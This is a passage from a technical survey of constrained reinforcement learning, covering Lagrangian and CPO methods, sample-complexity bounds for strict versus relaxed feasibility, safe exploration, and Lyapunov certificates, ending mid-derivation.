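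Müller and colleagues also analysed an agent that learns about its environment as it goes. They proved that its constraint violation regret over K episodes grows no faster than about K^0.93, so the bound on the average violation per episode shrinks in proportion to K^−0.07. Halving that bound takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. With parameters tuned by experiment, the agent did much better than the bound, so the slow rate may be partly a weakness of the proof.

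Lu and colleagues start from a different method called dual descent. It fixes the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on the constraint, finds a nearly optimal policy for an entropy-regularised problem at that value, and only then changes the multiplier. Each change therefore needs a long inner loop of policy updates. They show that a single policy update can replace the loop if the multiplier changes slowly enough. The best policy then also changes slowly, so the agent can stay close to it by starting each update from its previous policy.

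The agent learns faster still if it first comes close to the best policy for the initial Lagrange multiplier, which takes relatively few updates. It then stays close, and each update reduces its error faster. With K policy updates for each change of the multiplier, the total is of order 1/ε^(2+3/2^K), ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent is 3.5 for K = 1, 2.75 for K = 2 and 2.375 for K = 3, and it approaches 2 as K grows. The table shows how much each theorem's bound on the work grows when the target error is ten times smaller.

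| Method | Order of updates | Extra work for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10 billion times |
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε⁶ | 1 million times |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per price | 1/ε⁵ | 100,000 times |
| Lu and colleagues, the same after a good start | 1/ε^3.5 | about 3,200 times |
| Lu and colleagues, full inner loop | 1/ε² | 100 times |

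These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, and the theorems cover somewhat different problems, so the table compares how the bounds grow, not training times. Lu and colleagues count policy-gradient evaluations, the number of times the algorithm calculates how to improve the policy. The main theorems assume that every evaluation is exact. A real agent has to estimate the gradient from many episodes, so the number of evaluations doesn't measure how much data it needs. Lu and colleagues also analyse inexact evaluations, which add to the final error.

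After the last change to the Lagrange multiplier, the algorithm runs more policy updates with the multiplier fixed, 50 of them in the simplest test, and returns the result rather than the policy it had when training ended. Ding and colleagues consider a guarantee for such a policy weaker than one for the policies produced during training, because it does not show that training itself was stable. The difference matters mainly when the agent learns on a real system.

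The simplest test is nearly the same as the two-route example. One action earns a reward of 1, and the other earns a constraint reward of 1. The average constraint reward must be at least 0.7, so the best policy takes the first action 30% of the time. Over 1,000 updates, the standard method kept oscillating, while the new method approached the best policy.

### Starting in every state

Many earlier proofs about the final policy assume that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. A delivery robot, for example, would have to begin some episodes in the middle of a junction or at the edge of a staircase. An agent that always starts in the corner of a maze, as in Koprulu and colleagues' main example, does not satisfy this assumption.

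The assumption is useful because a policy's expected reward and cost don't depend on how it behaves in states it never visits. An agent might act badly in a distant part of the maze without affecting its measured cost until an update sends it there. If episodes can start anywhere, every policy visits every state at least occasionally, so mistakes in any state affect its expected reward and cost.

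The bounds can be poor even when the assumption holds. Ding and colleagues' optimistic method needs a smaller step size when some policy visits a state much more often than episodes start there. The ratio of these two frequencies can be as large as one divided by the smallest starting probability, which is a million if there are a million equally likely starting states.

Lu and colleagues list coverage as an assumption of Ding and colleagues' regularised method in small problems. But Ding and colleagues state that the method doesn't need it, and their theorem assumes only that some policy stays strictly below the limit. The theorem for the optimistic method does require coverage.

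Lu and colleagues' own theorems avoid the assumption, which brings them closer to how real agents train, but their experiments do not test this advantage. Besides the two-action problem, they used two grid worlds, with 21 and 25 states, and started episodes uniformly over all states in both. They also searched over parameter settings and reported only runs whose final violation was at most 0.001. Their method converged fastest in this comparison, which shows how quickly each method works after successful tuning but gives little evidence of how often an untuned run ends above the limit.

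None of these theorems covers the neural networks that most practical agents use. Lu and colleagues extend theirs to policies built from a fixed list of features, if the features can represent the agent's value estimates with an error of order ε⁴ or less. They leave more general policies and large control tasks to future work.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

An older line of work tried to limit the violation after every update. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), by Joshua Achiam and colleagues, presented an algorithm of the same name (CPO) as the first general-purpose method guaranteed to nearly satisfy the constraints at each iteration. CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that are close to the old policy and have an estimated cost within the limit. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies the difference between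 two probability distributions. The divergence, averaged over the states that the old policy visits, may be at most δ.

The second condition is needed because the cost estimate uses data from the old policy and becomes unreliable as the new policy moves away from it. OmniSafe's *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the documentation page of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, presents two bounds on what an update can do, one on lost reward and one on violation. The bound on violation is

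$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\; d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

where γ is the discount factor. To find α, compare two plans in each state: take one action from the new policy and then follow the old one, or follow the old policy throughout. The difference in expected cost, ignoring its sign, is largest in some state, and α is that largest value.

The bound is very loose for typical settings. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the multiplier in front of α is 0.1414 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound is useless once α reaches about 0.07. The bound guarantees an excess of at most 1 only if α is below about 0.0007. Because α is a maximum over all states while δ limits only an average, a large change in one rarely visited state can make α large even after a small update.

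Reducing δ tightens the bound slowly. To make the multiplier ten times smaller, the developer has to make δ a hundred times smaller, and the agent then learns in much smaller steps.

The bound also assumes that the algorithm solves each update exactly. In practice, CPO uses approximations and estimates from limited data, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* claims only that the trained agents approximately satisfied their constraints. Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, later tested CPO in Safety Gym and found that approximation errors kept it from fully meeting the constraints, while Lagrangian methods enforced them more reliably. CPO had stronger theoretical support than Lagrangian methods with neural networks had at the time, but this did not make its trained agents safer.

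### Results with neural networks

Recent tests on larger problems suggest that violations are still common. Zhang and colleagues tried to improve on classical and PID Lagrangian methods because these oscillate and frequently violate constraints. Their method uses active disturbance rejection control, which estimates unexpected influences on a system and corrects for them. They report up to 74% fewer violations, with the size of violations reduced by 89% and average cost by 67%.

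These percentages are relative to other methods, so they don't give the share of training runs that end above the limit. A 74% reduction could take the rate of violation from 40% to about 10%, or from 4% to about 1%. It is also the best case, because the reduction is reported as "up to" 74%. Lower average cost isn't always an improvement either, since reducing the cost of a policy that was already within the limit may only lower its reward.

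*HASARD* (2025) tests agents at three levels of difficulty in three-dimensional scenes based on the video game Doom. The agent sees only what is in front of it, and has to plan and predict what will happen soon. Popular methods faced clear trade-offs between reward and cost, so a ranking by reward alone would favour methods that ignore the constraint.

Averages and medians over training runs can hide failures. Suppose ten runs have a cost limit of 25, and five end with an expected cost of 15 and five with 30. The average is 22.5, which is within the limit, but half of the runs produced an unsafe policy. To judge how often a method fails, a developer needs the final cost of each run and the number of runs, because a few runs can easily miss an uncommon failure.

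### Why developers still use them

Lagrangian methods remain popular because they need little computation and work with almost any policy. Müller and colleagues point out that their primal-dual algorithm only has to evaluate the current policy for the reward and each constraint in every episode. The main alternative with strong guarantees solves a linear program with a variable for every combination of state and action. That is practical for a grid with 25 states but infeasible for a robot that uses camera images, because the number of possible images is enormous.

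Fast methods are also simple to add to existing training code. The developer only has to add a cost estimate and one number for each constraint. Ding and colleagues cite successful uses in navigation, autonomous driving, robotics and finance.

Some of the weaknesses in the theory matter less in practice. The two-route example is unusually harsh because the agent jumps between extremes. An agent that changes gradually passes close to the best policy on each swing, so a developer who saves policies regularly may find a good one among them. To find it, the developer needs to estimate each saved policy's cost accurately, then run a fresh test of the chosen one.

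## What a guarantee costs in data and prior knowledge

Fast methods tend to produce final policies just above or below the cost limit. An algorithm that guarantees a final policy within the limit needs more data than one whose final policy may slightly exceed it. An algorithm that guarantees safety throughout training also needs some prior knowledge of the environment.

### Relaxed and strict feasibility

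Relaxed feasibility lets the returned policy's expected cost exceed the limit d by a small error ε, while strict feasibility allows no excess. Both require a reward within ε of that of the best feasible policy, π*. An algorithm's sample complexity is the amount of data, usually counted in episodes, that it needs to meet one of these standards with high probability.

The difficulty of the strict version depends on the Slater constant ζ, the gap between the cost limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can reach. In the two-route example, ζ is 0.5. With several constraints, ζ is the largest margin by which a single policy can meet all of them at once. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) describes ζ as a measure of the feasible region's size and applies the same two standards to problems where each state and action is represented by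 a list of features.

When ζ is small, a small error in estimated cost can lose a lot of reward. Suppose the short route earns a reward of 1 and the long route earns 0. The short route costs 0.5, which is exactly the limit, so the best policy always takes it. If the agent overestimates this cost as 0.51, it has to take the long route some of the time to stay within the limit. If the long route costs 0, the agent can still take the short one 98% of the time. If the long route costs 0.49, the agent can take the short one only half the time, so an error of 0.01 in cost loses half the reward. Under relaxed feasibility with ε = 0.01 or more, the agent could always take the short route despite the error and lose no reward.

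### How much more data strict feasibility needs

In their 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues proved bounds for both standards in small CMDPs with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. The reward and cost of each step lie between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{episodes for relaxed feasibility and}\quad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{for strict feasibility.}$$

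The strict figure is H²/ζ² times the relaxed one. Since H is the largest possible cost of an episode, this ratio depends only on the Slater constant as a share of that maximum. The table shows the ratio for episodes of 20 steps. The last column assumes 25 states, 4 actions and ε = 1, for which the relaxed formula gives 800,000 episodes.

| Slater constant | Strict relative to relaxed | Strict formula, in episodes |
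|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 times | 3.2 million |
| 1 | 400 times | 320 million |
| 0.1 | 40,000 times | 32 billion |

The omitted constants and logarithmic factors may differ between the two bounds, so the table shows how the bounds scale but does not predict how long a real training run will take.

The extra factor arises because the algorithm has to aim below the limit. It trains against a lower limit, d − Δ, so that a policy with a small error in its estimated cost still meets d. Aiming lower also reduces reward. One policy that meets the lower limit is a mixture that follows the safest policy a fraction Δ/ζ of the time and π* otherwise. Its expected cost is at most d − Δ, and since no episode can earn more than H, it loses at most ΔH/ζ in reward. To keep this loss within ε/2, Liu and colleagues set

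$$\Delta=\frac{\zeta\varepsilon}{2H}$$

With H = 20 and ζ = ε = 1, Δ is 0.025, so the average error in estimated cost must be below 0.025. Relaxed feasibility instead raises the limit by ε/2, which allows an error of 0.5. Strict feasibility therefore requires cost estimates that are 20 times more precise. The data needed grows with the square of the precision, which gives the factor of 400.

In each episode, the algorithm runs many primal-dual updates on its current estimate of the environment and mixes the resulting policies. After training, it returns a mixture of the policies from all episodes. As with the classical Lagrangian proofs, "zero violation" therefore applies only to the average over the random draw of a policy from this mixture.

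Computing time also increases. For strict feasibility, the number of updates in each episode is of order H⁶/(ζ⁴ε²), or 64 million for H = 20 and ζ = ε = 1, again ignoring constants. For relaxed feasibility, it is of order H⁴/ε⁴, or 160,000 for the same values.

### Whether a better algorithm could avoid the extra data

A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm needs at least a certain amount of data on the hardest problems of some class. For relaxed feasibility, Liu and colleagues' bound matches an existing lower bound for unconstrained reinforcement learning. So if small violations are acceptable, adding a constraint does not change how the worst-case amount of data grows.

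The matching lower bound for strict feasibility comes from Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*. They studied discounted problems and gave the agent a simulator that can sample the result of any action in any state. Even with this advantage, every algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

samples in the worst case. Their proof uses a family of CMDPs that are identical except for the probability that one action in one state leaves the agent where it is. A tiny difference in that probability determines whether the best policy is feasible, so the algorithm has to examine every combination of state and action very precisely.

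Liu and colleagues apply this result to episodes by replacing 1/(1 − γ) with H. They argue that learning from ordinary episodes can't be easier than learning with a simulator, because a simulator can always generate ordinary episodes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives an upper bound that also grows with 1/ζ² for agents that maximise average reward per step. Its algorithm also tightens the limit.

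These algorithms take ζ as an input, but a developer may not know its value. Vaswani and colleagues show that an agent with a simulator can estimate it to within a factor of 2 from additional samples. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) notes that ζ is hard to estimate in practice, but that any known positive lower bound on ζ also works, though it changes the data requirement. If ζ is 1 but the developer knows only that it is at least 0.1, using 0.1 in the formula makes the requirement 100 times larger.

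A developer who can give up some reward can use less data by running the relaxed algorithm with a limit of d − ε. The returned policy may exceed that limit by up to ε, so it still meets d. By the same mixing argument as before, the loss in reward is at most ε + εH/ζ. With H = 20 and ε = 0.5, this bound is 1.5 if ζ is 10. If ζ is 1, it is 10.5, more than half of the largest possible reward. Strict feasibility takes more data because it requires zero violation and nearly the best reward together.

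### Why safety during training needs prior knowledge

With enough data, an agent can return a safe policy. Staying safe in every training episode is harder, because the agent has to collect that data by taking actions before it knows whether they are safe.

Even the first episode can be impossible to make safe. Suppose an agent has two routes and knows that one has cost 0 and the other has cost 1, but not which is which. The limit on expected cost is 0.25. If the agent takes the left route with probability p, its expected cost is either p or 1 − p, depending on which route has cost 1. At least one of these values is 0.5 or more, so every policy breaks the limit in at least one of the two cases. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes a more extreme version, the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one action has unbounded positive reward, the other has unbounded negative reward, and the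 agent can only guess which is which.

If the agent knows one safe action, it can at least begin. It may still never learn whether another action is safe. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent must respect the limit in every environment that is consistent with what it knows.
2. Two of these environments differ only in the effect of one action that the agent has never taken. In one environment, any use of the action breaks the limit, and in the other it is harmless.
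3. Until the agent takes the action, everything it observes is the same in both environments.
4. Where the action is harmless, a policy that avoids it earns at least some fixed amount g less per episode than the best policy.

A safe agent never takes the action in the harmful environment. Its data are the same in the harmless environment, so it never takes the action there either. Over T episodes in the harmless environment, it loses at least gT in reward.

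*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves a result of this kind. The loss remains even if the agent knows the exact cost of every action it can already show to be safe, as long as those costs give no information about the other actions.

Allowing a small probability of failure hardly changes the conclusion. If the agent may break the limit in 5% of training runs, it can take the action in at most 5% of runs in the harmful environment. The same must then be true in the harmless environment, so in at least 95% of runs the agent never discovers the better action.

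### What could replace a risky trial

Methods for safe exploration have to make at least one of these premises false. The simplest way is to use the slack between the limit and the expected cost of a policy the agent knows is below it. If the agent also knows the maximum cost of a new action, it can take that action with a small enough probability to keep its expected cost within the limit. The agent in the two-route example could first try the short route this way. This does not work if the limit is zero or the possible harm is unbounded, and it limits only the average cost.

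Smoothness, meaning that similar actions have similar costs, can help. Suppose the limit is 1, a robot's cost at a speed of 1 metre per second is 0.4, and the cost changes by at most 0.5 for each additional metre per second. The robot can safely try any speed up to 2.2 metres per second. If it then measures a cost of 0.6 at that speed, it can safely go up to 3. The robot learns about actions it has never taken from ones it has, so the data no longer look the same in both environments.

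The robot still needs a safe speed to start from and a correct bound on how fast the cost changes. It also can't cross an unsafe range to reach safe actions on the other side. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) assumes a smoothness condition on costs but no known safe actions, and aims to minimise violations during learning rather than avoid them altogether. Earlier methods that started from known safe actions could stay safe throughout learning with high probability.

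A simulator lets the agent try the action without doing damage, but it has to predict the action's effects correctly. If its designers worked from records in which nobody took the action, its prediction is a guess, and the agent still can't tell the harmful environment from the harmless one. Vaswani and colleagues assume a perfect simulator, so their agent's trials harm nobody and it needs no known safe policy. It still needs at least as much data as their lower bound specifies.

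Demonstrations from a careful expert can provide a safe starting policy, but they are less informative about actions the expert avoided, which may have been dangerous or just not useful. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) calls inferring constraints from demonstrations ill-posed, since many sets of constraints fit the same expert behaviour. To avoid excessive caution, many methods choose the most concise set that fits. In the two-environment problem, such a method may treat the untried action as safe in both environments, which would be wrong in one of them. Knowing the expert's goal helps, because an expert who passes up an obviously rewarding action probably has a reason.

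An agent can avoid some harms by responding to a warning sign. For example, if a motor heats up before it burns out, the agent can stop when the temperature rises. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains agents with a "safety index" that rises quickly for potentially dangerous actions. The agents had no violations in any test environment after training converged, but they had to learn the index from experience, so this result does not show that they were safe while learning it. A warning sign protects an agent from the start of training only if the sign appears before the harm and the agent already knows what the sign means.

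An agent without any of this knowledge may still be able to limit the number of unsafe trials. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) studies an agent that chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of options, some of them unsafe. Its algorithm detects every unsafe option after a finite expected number of rounds. Detecting them sooner makes the algorithm more likely to discard safe options by mistake.

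### Knowing a safe policy and knowing that one exists

How much violation an agent can avoid depends on whether it knows a particular safe policy or only that one exists. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) analysed both cases in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. In the first, the agent knows a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, and knows that cost. With high probability, their algorithm then stays within the limit in every training episode, while its total lost reward grows only with the square root of the number of episodes.

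The algorithm deliberately overestimates both the reward of rarely tried actions, to encourage the agent to explore, and their cost, to keep it from exploring unsafely. Both errors shrink as the agent gathers data. At first, the agent follows the known policy. Suppose that policy costs 3 and the limit is 5. Once the cautious estimate of its cost falls below the midpoint, 4, the agent picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those with a cautious cost estimate of 5 or less. Wendl and colleagues similarly fall back on a safe prior policy in continuous systems when their model is too uncertain to show that an action is safe.

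In the other case, the agent knows that some policy has a given cost below the limit, but not which policy. Liu, Zhou and colleagues prove a bound on the total violation that does not grow with the number of episodes. Their algorithm adds a safety margin to the constraint and gradually reduces that margin.

This result is weaker than it may seem because it bounds the positive part of the signed total violation, so cautious episodes can offset unsafe ones. The bound's constant can also be very large. For 25 states, 4 actions, episodes of 20 steps and a safe policy 1 below the limit, its main term is about 200 billion, ignoring constant factors and logarithms. No episode can exceed the limit by more than 20, so a bound of that size would be uninformative for the first 10 billion episodes.

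Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, obtained a constant bound without letting episodes offset each other. Their setting is also harder because rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes. The table shows how their bounds depend on the number of episodes T and on the safety margin, for margins below 1, and omits other factors. All the results hold with high probability.

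| What the agent knows | Total violation during training | Lost reward |
|---|---|---|
| Some policy meets the limit | Order √T | Order √T |
| Some policy is below the limit by ζ | Constant, of order 1/ζ⁴ | Order √T/ζ², plus a constant of order 1/ζ⁴ |
| A particular policy is below the limit by m, and its cost | None | Order √T/m² |

With a known safe policy, the agent begins each episode by choosing at random between that policy and a more ambitious one, with probabilities that keep expected cost within the limit even under a cautious estimate. Before it has any data, it assumes that the ambitious policy incurs the maximum possible cost. If the limit is 5, the safe policy costs 0 and an episode can cost at most 20, the agent initially follows the ambitious policy in a quarter of its episodes. If the safe policy costs 4, it does so in only one in sixteen. When the safe policy only just meets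 the limit, the agent can therefore rarely follow the ambitious policy and learn from it.

When the agent knows only that a safe policy exists, it first searches for one. It concentrates on reducing cost until its measured costs are so far below the limit that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. It then treats a mixture of the policies it has used so far as its known safe policy. All the violation occurs during this search. The bound on the search's length grows with 1/ζ⁴, so halving ζ makes it 16 times larger.

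Stradi and colleagues think a safe policy is often known in practice, because many systems can do nothing. This seems reasonable for a robot arm that can stay still, but less so for a car already moving in traffic. For the case where no safe policy is known, they cite an impossibility result from *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022). Bernasconi and colleagues also show that knowing a strategy strictly within the limit is enough for lost reward to grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

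### The price of a small safety margin

Even an agent that knows a safe policy must give up some reward. Stradi and colleagues prove this with a problem that has one state, two actions and a cost limit of 0.5. The safe action earns nothing and has an expected cost of 0.5 − ζ. The other action earns 0.5, and its expected cost is either 0.5 or slightly more.

Suppose the agent has 10,000 episodes, and the possible excess is about 0.0035. Each measured cost is randomly 0 or 1, so an average over the 10,000 episodes would typically be off by about 0.005. This error is larger than the excess, so the agent can't reliably tell the two cases apart. To avoid violations in the higher-cost case, it has to mix in the safe action 3.4% of the time if ζ is 0.1, or 26% of the time if ζ is 0.01. It must do much the same in the other case, where the caution is unnecessary.

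By the theorem, the lost reward in that case is at least √(2T)/(32ζ) with probability close to 3/4. Over 10,000 episodes, that is about 44 when ζ is 0.1 and 442 when ζ is 0.01, while the best policy would earn 5,000. The result applies to every algorithm whose total violation grows more slowly than √T, so allowing a small constant total violation doesn't remove the loss.

This lost reward is closely related to the extra data needed for strict feasibility. If an agent's total lost reward after K episodes is C√K/ζ, its average loss per episode falls to ε when K reaches C²/(ε²ζ²), which contains the same factor of 1/ζ² as the extra data.

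Stradi and colleagues' lower bound grows with 1/ζ, but their upper bounds grow with 1/ζ² when the margin is small, so a better algorithm or a better proof may be possible. When rewards follow a fixed distribution, the main term of Liu, Zhou and colleagues' bound already grows with the inverse of the known policy's margin rather than its square.

### Worst-case bounds and practical cost

Most real problems are easier than the ones these bounds describe. The table for strict feasibility gives 320 million episodes for a problem with only 25 states, and Vaswani and colleagues designed their hard examples so that the important differences would be almost impossible to detect. An agent needs roughly 1,600 times less data to establish that a policy is safe when its cost is 0.2 below the limit than when it is 0.005 below.

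The objection is a good reason not to use the formulas as forecasts. Müller and colleagues' agent, for example, did much better in experiments than their theorem guaranteed. Algorithms can also use less data when a problem is easy. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) proposes an adaptive search for the best safe option, in which earlier results guide later measurements. An adaptive method can stop testing an option once it is clearly unsafe or clearly worse than another.

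But the bounds can also underestimate the data needed in practice. They assume few states, while a robot with a camera has far more possible states than it could ever visit. The scaling with ζ is useful in either case, because a developer can often change ζ. For example, adding a reliable emergency stop may lower the cost of the safest policy and so reduce the data needed to prove that a better one is safe.

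The objection is much weaker against the two-environment argument, which does not depend on large constants or unusually difficult problems. A cleaning robot that has never used a certain solvent may have no way to tell whether that solvent will damage the floor. If most solvents are harmless, trying this one will usually be fine, but the robot has that evidence only if someone supplies it before training.

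## Lyapunov certificates

An agent that knows a safe policy can improve it in small steps and check that each new version is still safe. It can check this with a Lyapunov function, which gives every state a number and has to satisfy an inequality at each step. The idea comes from control theory, where the number often represents energy that a system loses as it comes to rest.

Researchers use the term "Lyapunov certificate" for two different certificates. One bounds the expected cost of an episode in a CMDP. The other proves stability, which means that a system starting anywhere in some region stays there and settles at a target, as when a drone returns to a level hover. Neither certificate implies the other, because a drone can cross a no-fly zone on its way back to the hover, and a patrolling robot can have zero cost without ever settling.

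### Bounding the cost of an episode

By their own account, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to use Lyapunov functions for the constraint in a CMDP. Let c(s) be the cost of state s, and let s′ be the next state. A function L that is never negative, and is zero once the episode ends, certifies a policy π if

$$L(s)\;\ge\; c(s)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[L(s')\big]\ \text{ in every state } s,\qquad\text{and}\qquad L(s_0)\le d$$

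L(s) works like a cost allowance for the rest of the episode. It must be at least the cost of the current step plus the average allowance in the next state, and its value at the starting state s₀ can be at most the cost limit d.

The proof that π respects the limit applies the inequality once per step. For an episode of T steps,

$$L(s_0)\ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c(s_0)+L(s_1)\big]\ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c(s_0)+c(s_1)+L(s_2)\big]\ge\dots\ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(s_t)\Big]$$

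The right-hand side is the policy's expected cost, so that cost is at most L(s₀), which is at most d. The proof uses no other fact about π, so it holds for every policy that satisfies the inequality with the same L.

A Lyapunov certificate replaces one condition on the whole episode with a separate test in each state. If the agent knows the transition probabilities, it can solve a small linear program in each state to find the best action probabilities that pass the test.

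The allowance depends on the current state and not on the cost so far. An agent that has already hit several obstacles by bad luck has the same allowance as one that reached the same state without hitting any. The certificate therefore limits only the expected cost.

### Sharing out the slack

A safe baseline policy supplies the function L. The baseline's expected remaining cost equals the cost of the current step plus the expected remaining cost from the next state, so it satisfies the inequality exactly. But if the agent used this function unchanged, it could never choose an action that raised expected cost, even with a baseline far below the limit. Chow and colleagues therefore add an extra allowance ε for each remaining step. If ε is the same in every state, its largest safe value is

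$$\varepsilon=\frac{d-J_c(\pi_B)}{\text{expected number of steps under } \pi_B}$$

where $\pi_B$ is the baseline policy and $J_c(\pi_B)$ its expected cost.

Suppose the limit is 1, the baseline's expected cost is 0.4, and an episode lasts ten steps. The slack is 0.6, so the new policy may add 0.06 to expected cost at each step. If a shortcut would add 0.1, the agent can take it with probability 0.6. If it does so at every step, its expected cost is 0.4 + 10 × 0.06 = 1. If costs are discounted by a factor γ, 1/(1 − γ) replaces the number of steps, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the allowed increase per step from 0.06 to 0.006.

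Dividing the slack equally among the steps can waste it. Suppose a shortcut at the first step earns a reward of 10 and adds 0.6 to the cost, while a shortcut at each of the other nine steps earns 1 and adds 0.1. The best policy always takes the first shortcut and none of the others, for a reward of 10. With equal shares, the agent can take the first shortcut only 10% of the time and the others 60% of the time, which earns 1 + 5.4 = 6.4.

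Repeating the procedure doesn't help in this example. Chow and colleagues' safe policy iteration treats each new policy as the next baseline and recalculates L. The new policy's cost is already exactly 1, so no slack is left. The agent can't take the first shortcut more often, and giving up the others would lower its reward, so the reward stays at 6.4. Chow and colleagues prove that every new policy is feasible and performs at least as well as the last, but say the algorithm isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy.

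A suitable L provably admits an optimal policy if the baseline is close enough to an optimal policy. This condition is strict. In the ten-step example, with a maximum cost of 1 per step, the baseline's action probabilities may differ from the optimal policy's by no more than 0.003 in any state, which leaves the agent almost nothing to learn.

The agent could also divide the slack unequally. Chow and colleagues show that the division with the largest total allowance, summed over states, puts all the slack in the state that the baseline visits least. If the baseline visits that state once in ten episodes on average, the allowance there is 0.6/0.1 = 6, but the agent rarely gets to use it. Chow and colleagues divide the slack equally in their versions for neural networks.

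### Results in a grid world

Chow and colleagues tested the method on a 25 × 25 grid in which the agent travels to a goal and incurs a cost of 1 each time it is on an obstacle. The cost limit was 5, and 5% of moves went in a random direction. In the first tests, the algorithms knew the transition probabilities. Safe policy iteration found feasible policies with good rewards whether obstacles covered none of the grid or half of it. The Lagrangian method was nearly optimal in most settings but began to exceed the limit as obstacles became denser. Four other, more cautious methods stayed within the limit but barely improved on the baseline.

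In the second set of tests, the agents learned with neural networks, some from an image of the map. Chow and colleagues made these tests harder by starting from a random policy, so the agents had no safe baseline at first. Once a Lyapunov agent found a safe policy, all its later policies were safe too. The Lagrangian agents violated the limit more frequently and often earned less reward. The results are encouraging, but the theorems cover only small problems with known transition probabilities.

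### When a neural network estimates the cost

The proof requires correct cost values in every state, but a neural network provides only estimates. Small errors add up because the agent repeats them at each step. If the network in the ten-step example underestimates the extra cost by 0.02 per step, the agent adds 0.08 at each step instead of 0.06, and its expected cost is 1.2.

Long tasks require more precise cost estimates. With a limit of 25, a baseline cost of 15 and a discount factor of 0.99, the slack is 0.1 per step. The network therefore has to estimate the differences in expected cost between actions to well within 0.1, when the expected costs themselves are all about 15. The agent also looks for actions with high reward and low estimated cost, so it tends to choose ones whose cost the network has underestimated.

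*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to robots with continuous actions. One version corrects the policy network's parameters after each update. The other adds a final layer that changes a proposed action by the smallest amount needed to satisfy the Lyapunov inequality. Both use a linear approximation of the inequality. The first also averages it over sampled states, which makes the constraint essentially the same as CPO's. The paper claims safety throughout training only when "ignoring errors resulting from function approximation".

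In simulated locomotion tasks, the Lyapunov agents' costs soon settled below the limit, while the Lagrangian agents' costs hovered around it. In a robot navigation task, every algorithm finished above the limit on collision energy. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors, randomness and a limit that may have been too strict. The Lyapunov agents still reached the goal within the collision limit more often than the others.

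They then put one trained policy on a physical robot, which travelled 500 metres through an office with narrow corridors and people walking about. It avoided the obstacles and sometimes stopped when it could not find a clear path. The trial is good evidence about that policy, but it does not test whether the policies were safe during training.

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, ran a harder test of training safety on 12 Safety Gym tasks. They reimplemented Chow and colleagues' second method because the original code was unavailable. Between 0% and 98% of its training policies were unsafe, depending on the task. The zeros all came from a four-legged robot that earned less than 1% of an unconstrained agent's reward, so they show little about safe learning. In each of the other eight tasks, at least 12% of the policies were unsafe.

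Both CPO and the method of Chow and colleagues have a recovery rule. If a policy exceeds the cost limit, the agent trains only to reduce cost until the policy is safe again. Sikchi and colleagues suspected that this rule, rather than the certificate, provided most of the safety. They tested an agent that had only the rule and maximised reward alone while its policy was safe. They describe this agent as competitive with both methods on safety and reward.

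Their figures only partly support that conclusion. The simple agent earned at least as much reward as Chow and colleagues' method in ten of the 12 tasks, but more of its policies were unsafe in eight. In one box-pushing task, 79% of its policies were unsafe, compared with 23% for Chow and colleagues' method. The approximate Lyapunov constraint therefore seems to have prevented some violations that the recovery rule alone did not.

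Sikchi and colleagues' own method keeps the Lyapunov inequality but adds a penalty that grows without bound as the extra cost approaches ε, so the agent normally stays some distance from the boundary. At most 4% of its policies were unsafe in 11 of the 12 tasks, but 34% were unsafe in the other, where even agents trained only to reduce cost did not become safe. The method's caution reduced its reward. In the easiest navigation task, it earned 48% of the unconstrained reward and 4% of its policies were unsafe, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 83% of that reward and 48% of its policies were unsafe.

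These results come from three runs per task, and a reimplemented competing method may perform worse than the original. A separate small experiment supports the explanation based on estimation errors. When Sikchi and colleagues used fewer samples to estimate cost, violations rose quickly for CPO and for Chow and colleagues' method, but less for Sikchi and colleagues' own method.

### Stability and the region of attraction

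The second kind of Lyapunov function, V, is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases as the system moves. V usually decreases only in part of the state space, so the designer looks for a level c such that V decreases in every state with V ≤ c, except the target. A system that starts in this set of states can't leave it, because V would have to rise above c. The set therefore lies inside the region of attraction, which contains every starting state from which the system converges to the target.

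Suppose a controlled device is a distance x from its target, and x changes at the rate −x + x³. The controller provides the −x, which pulls the device back, and the x³ pushes it away. With V = x², the rate of change of V is

$$2x(-x+x^3)=-2x^2(1-x^2)$$

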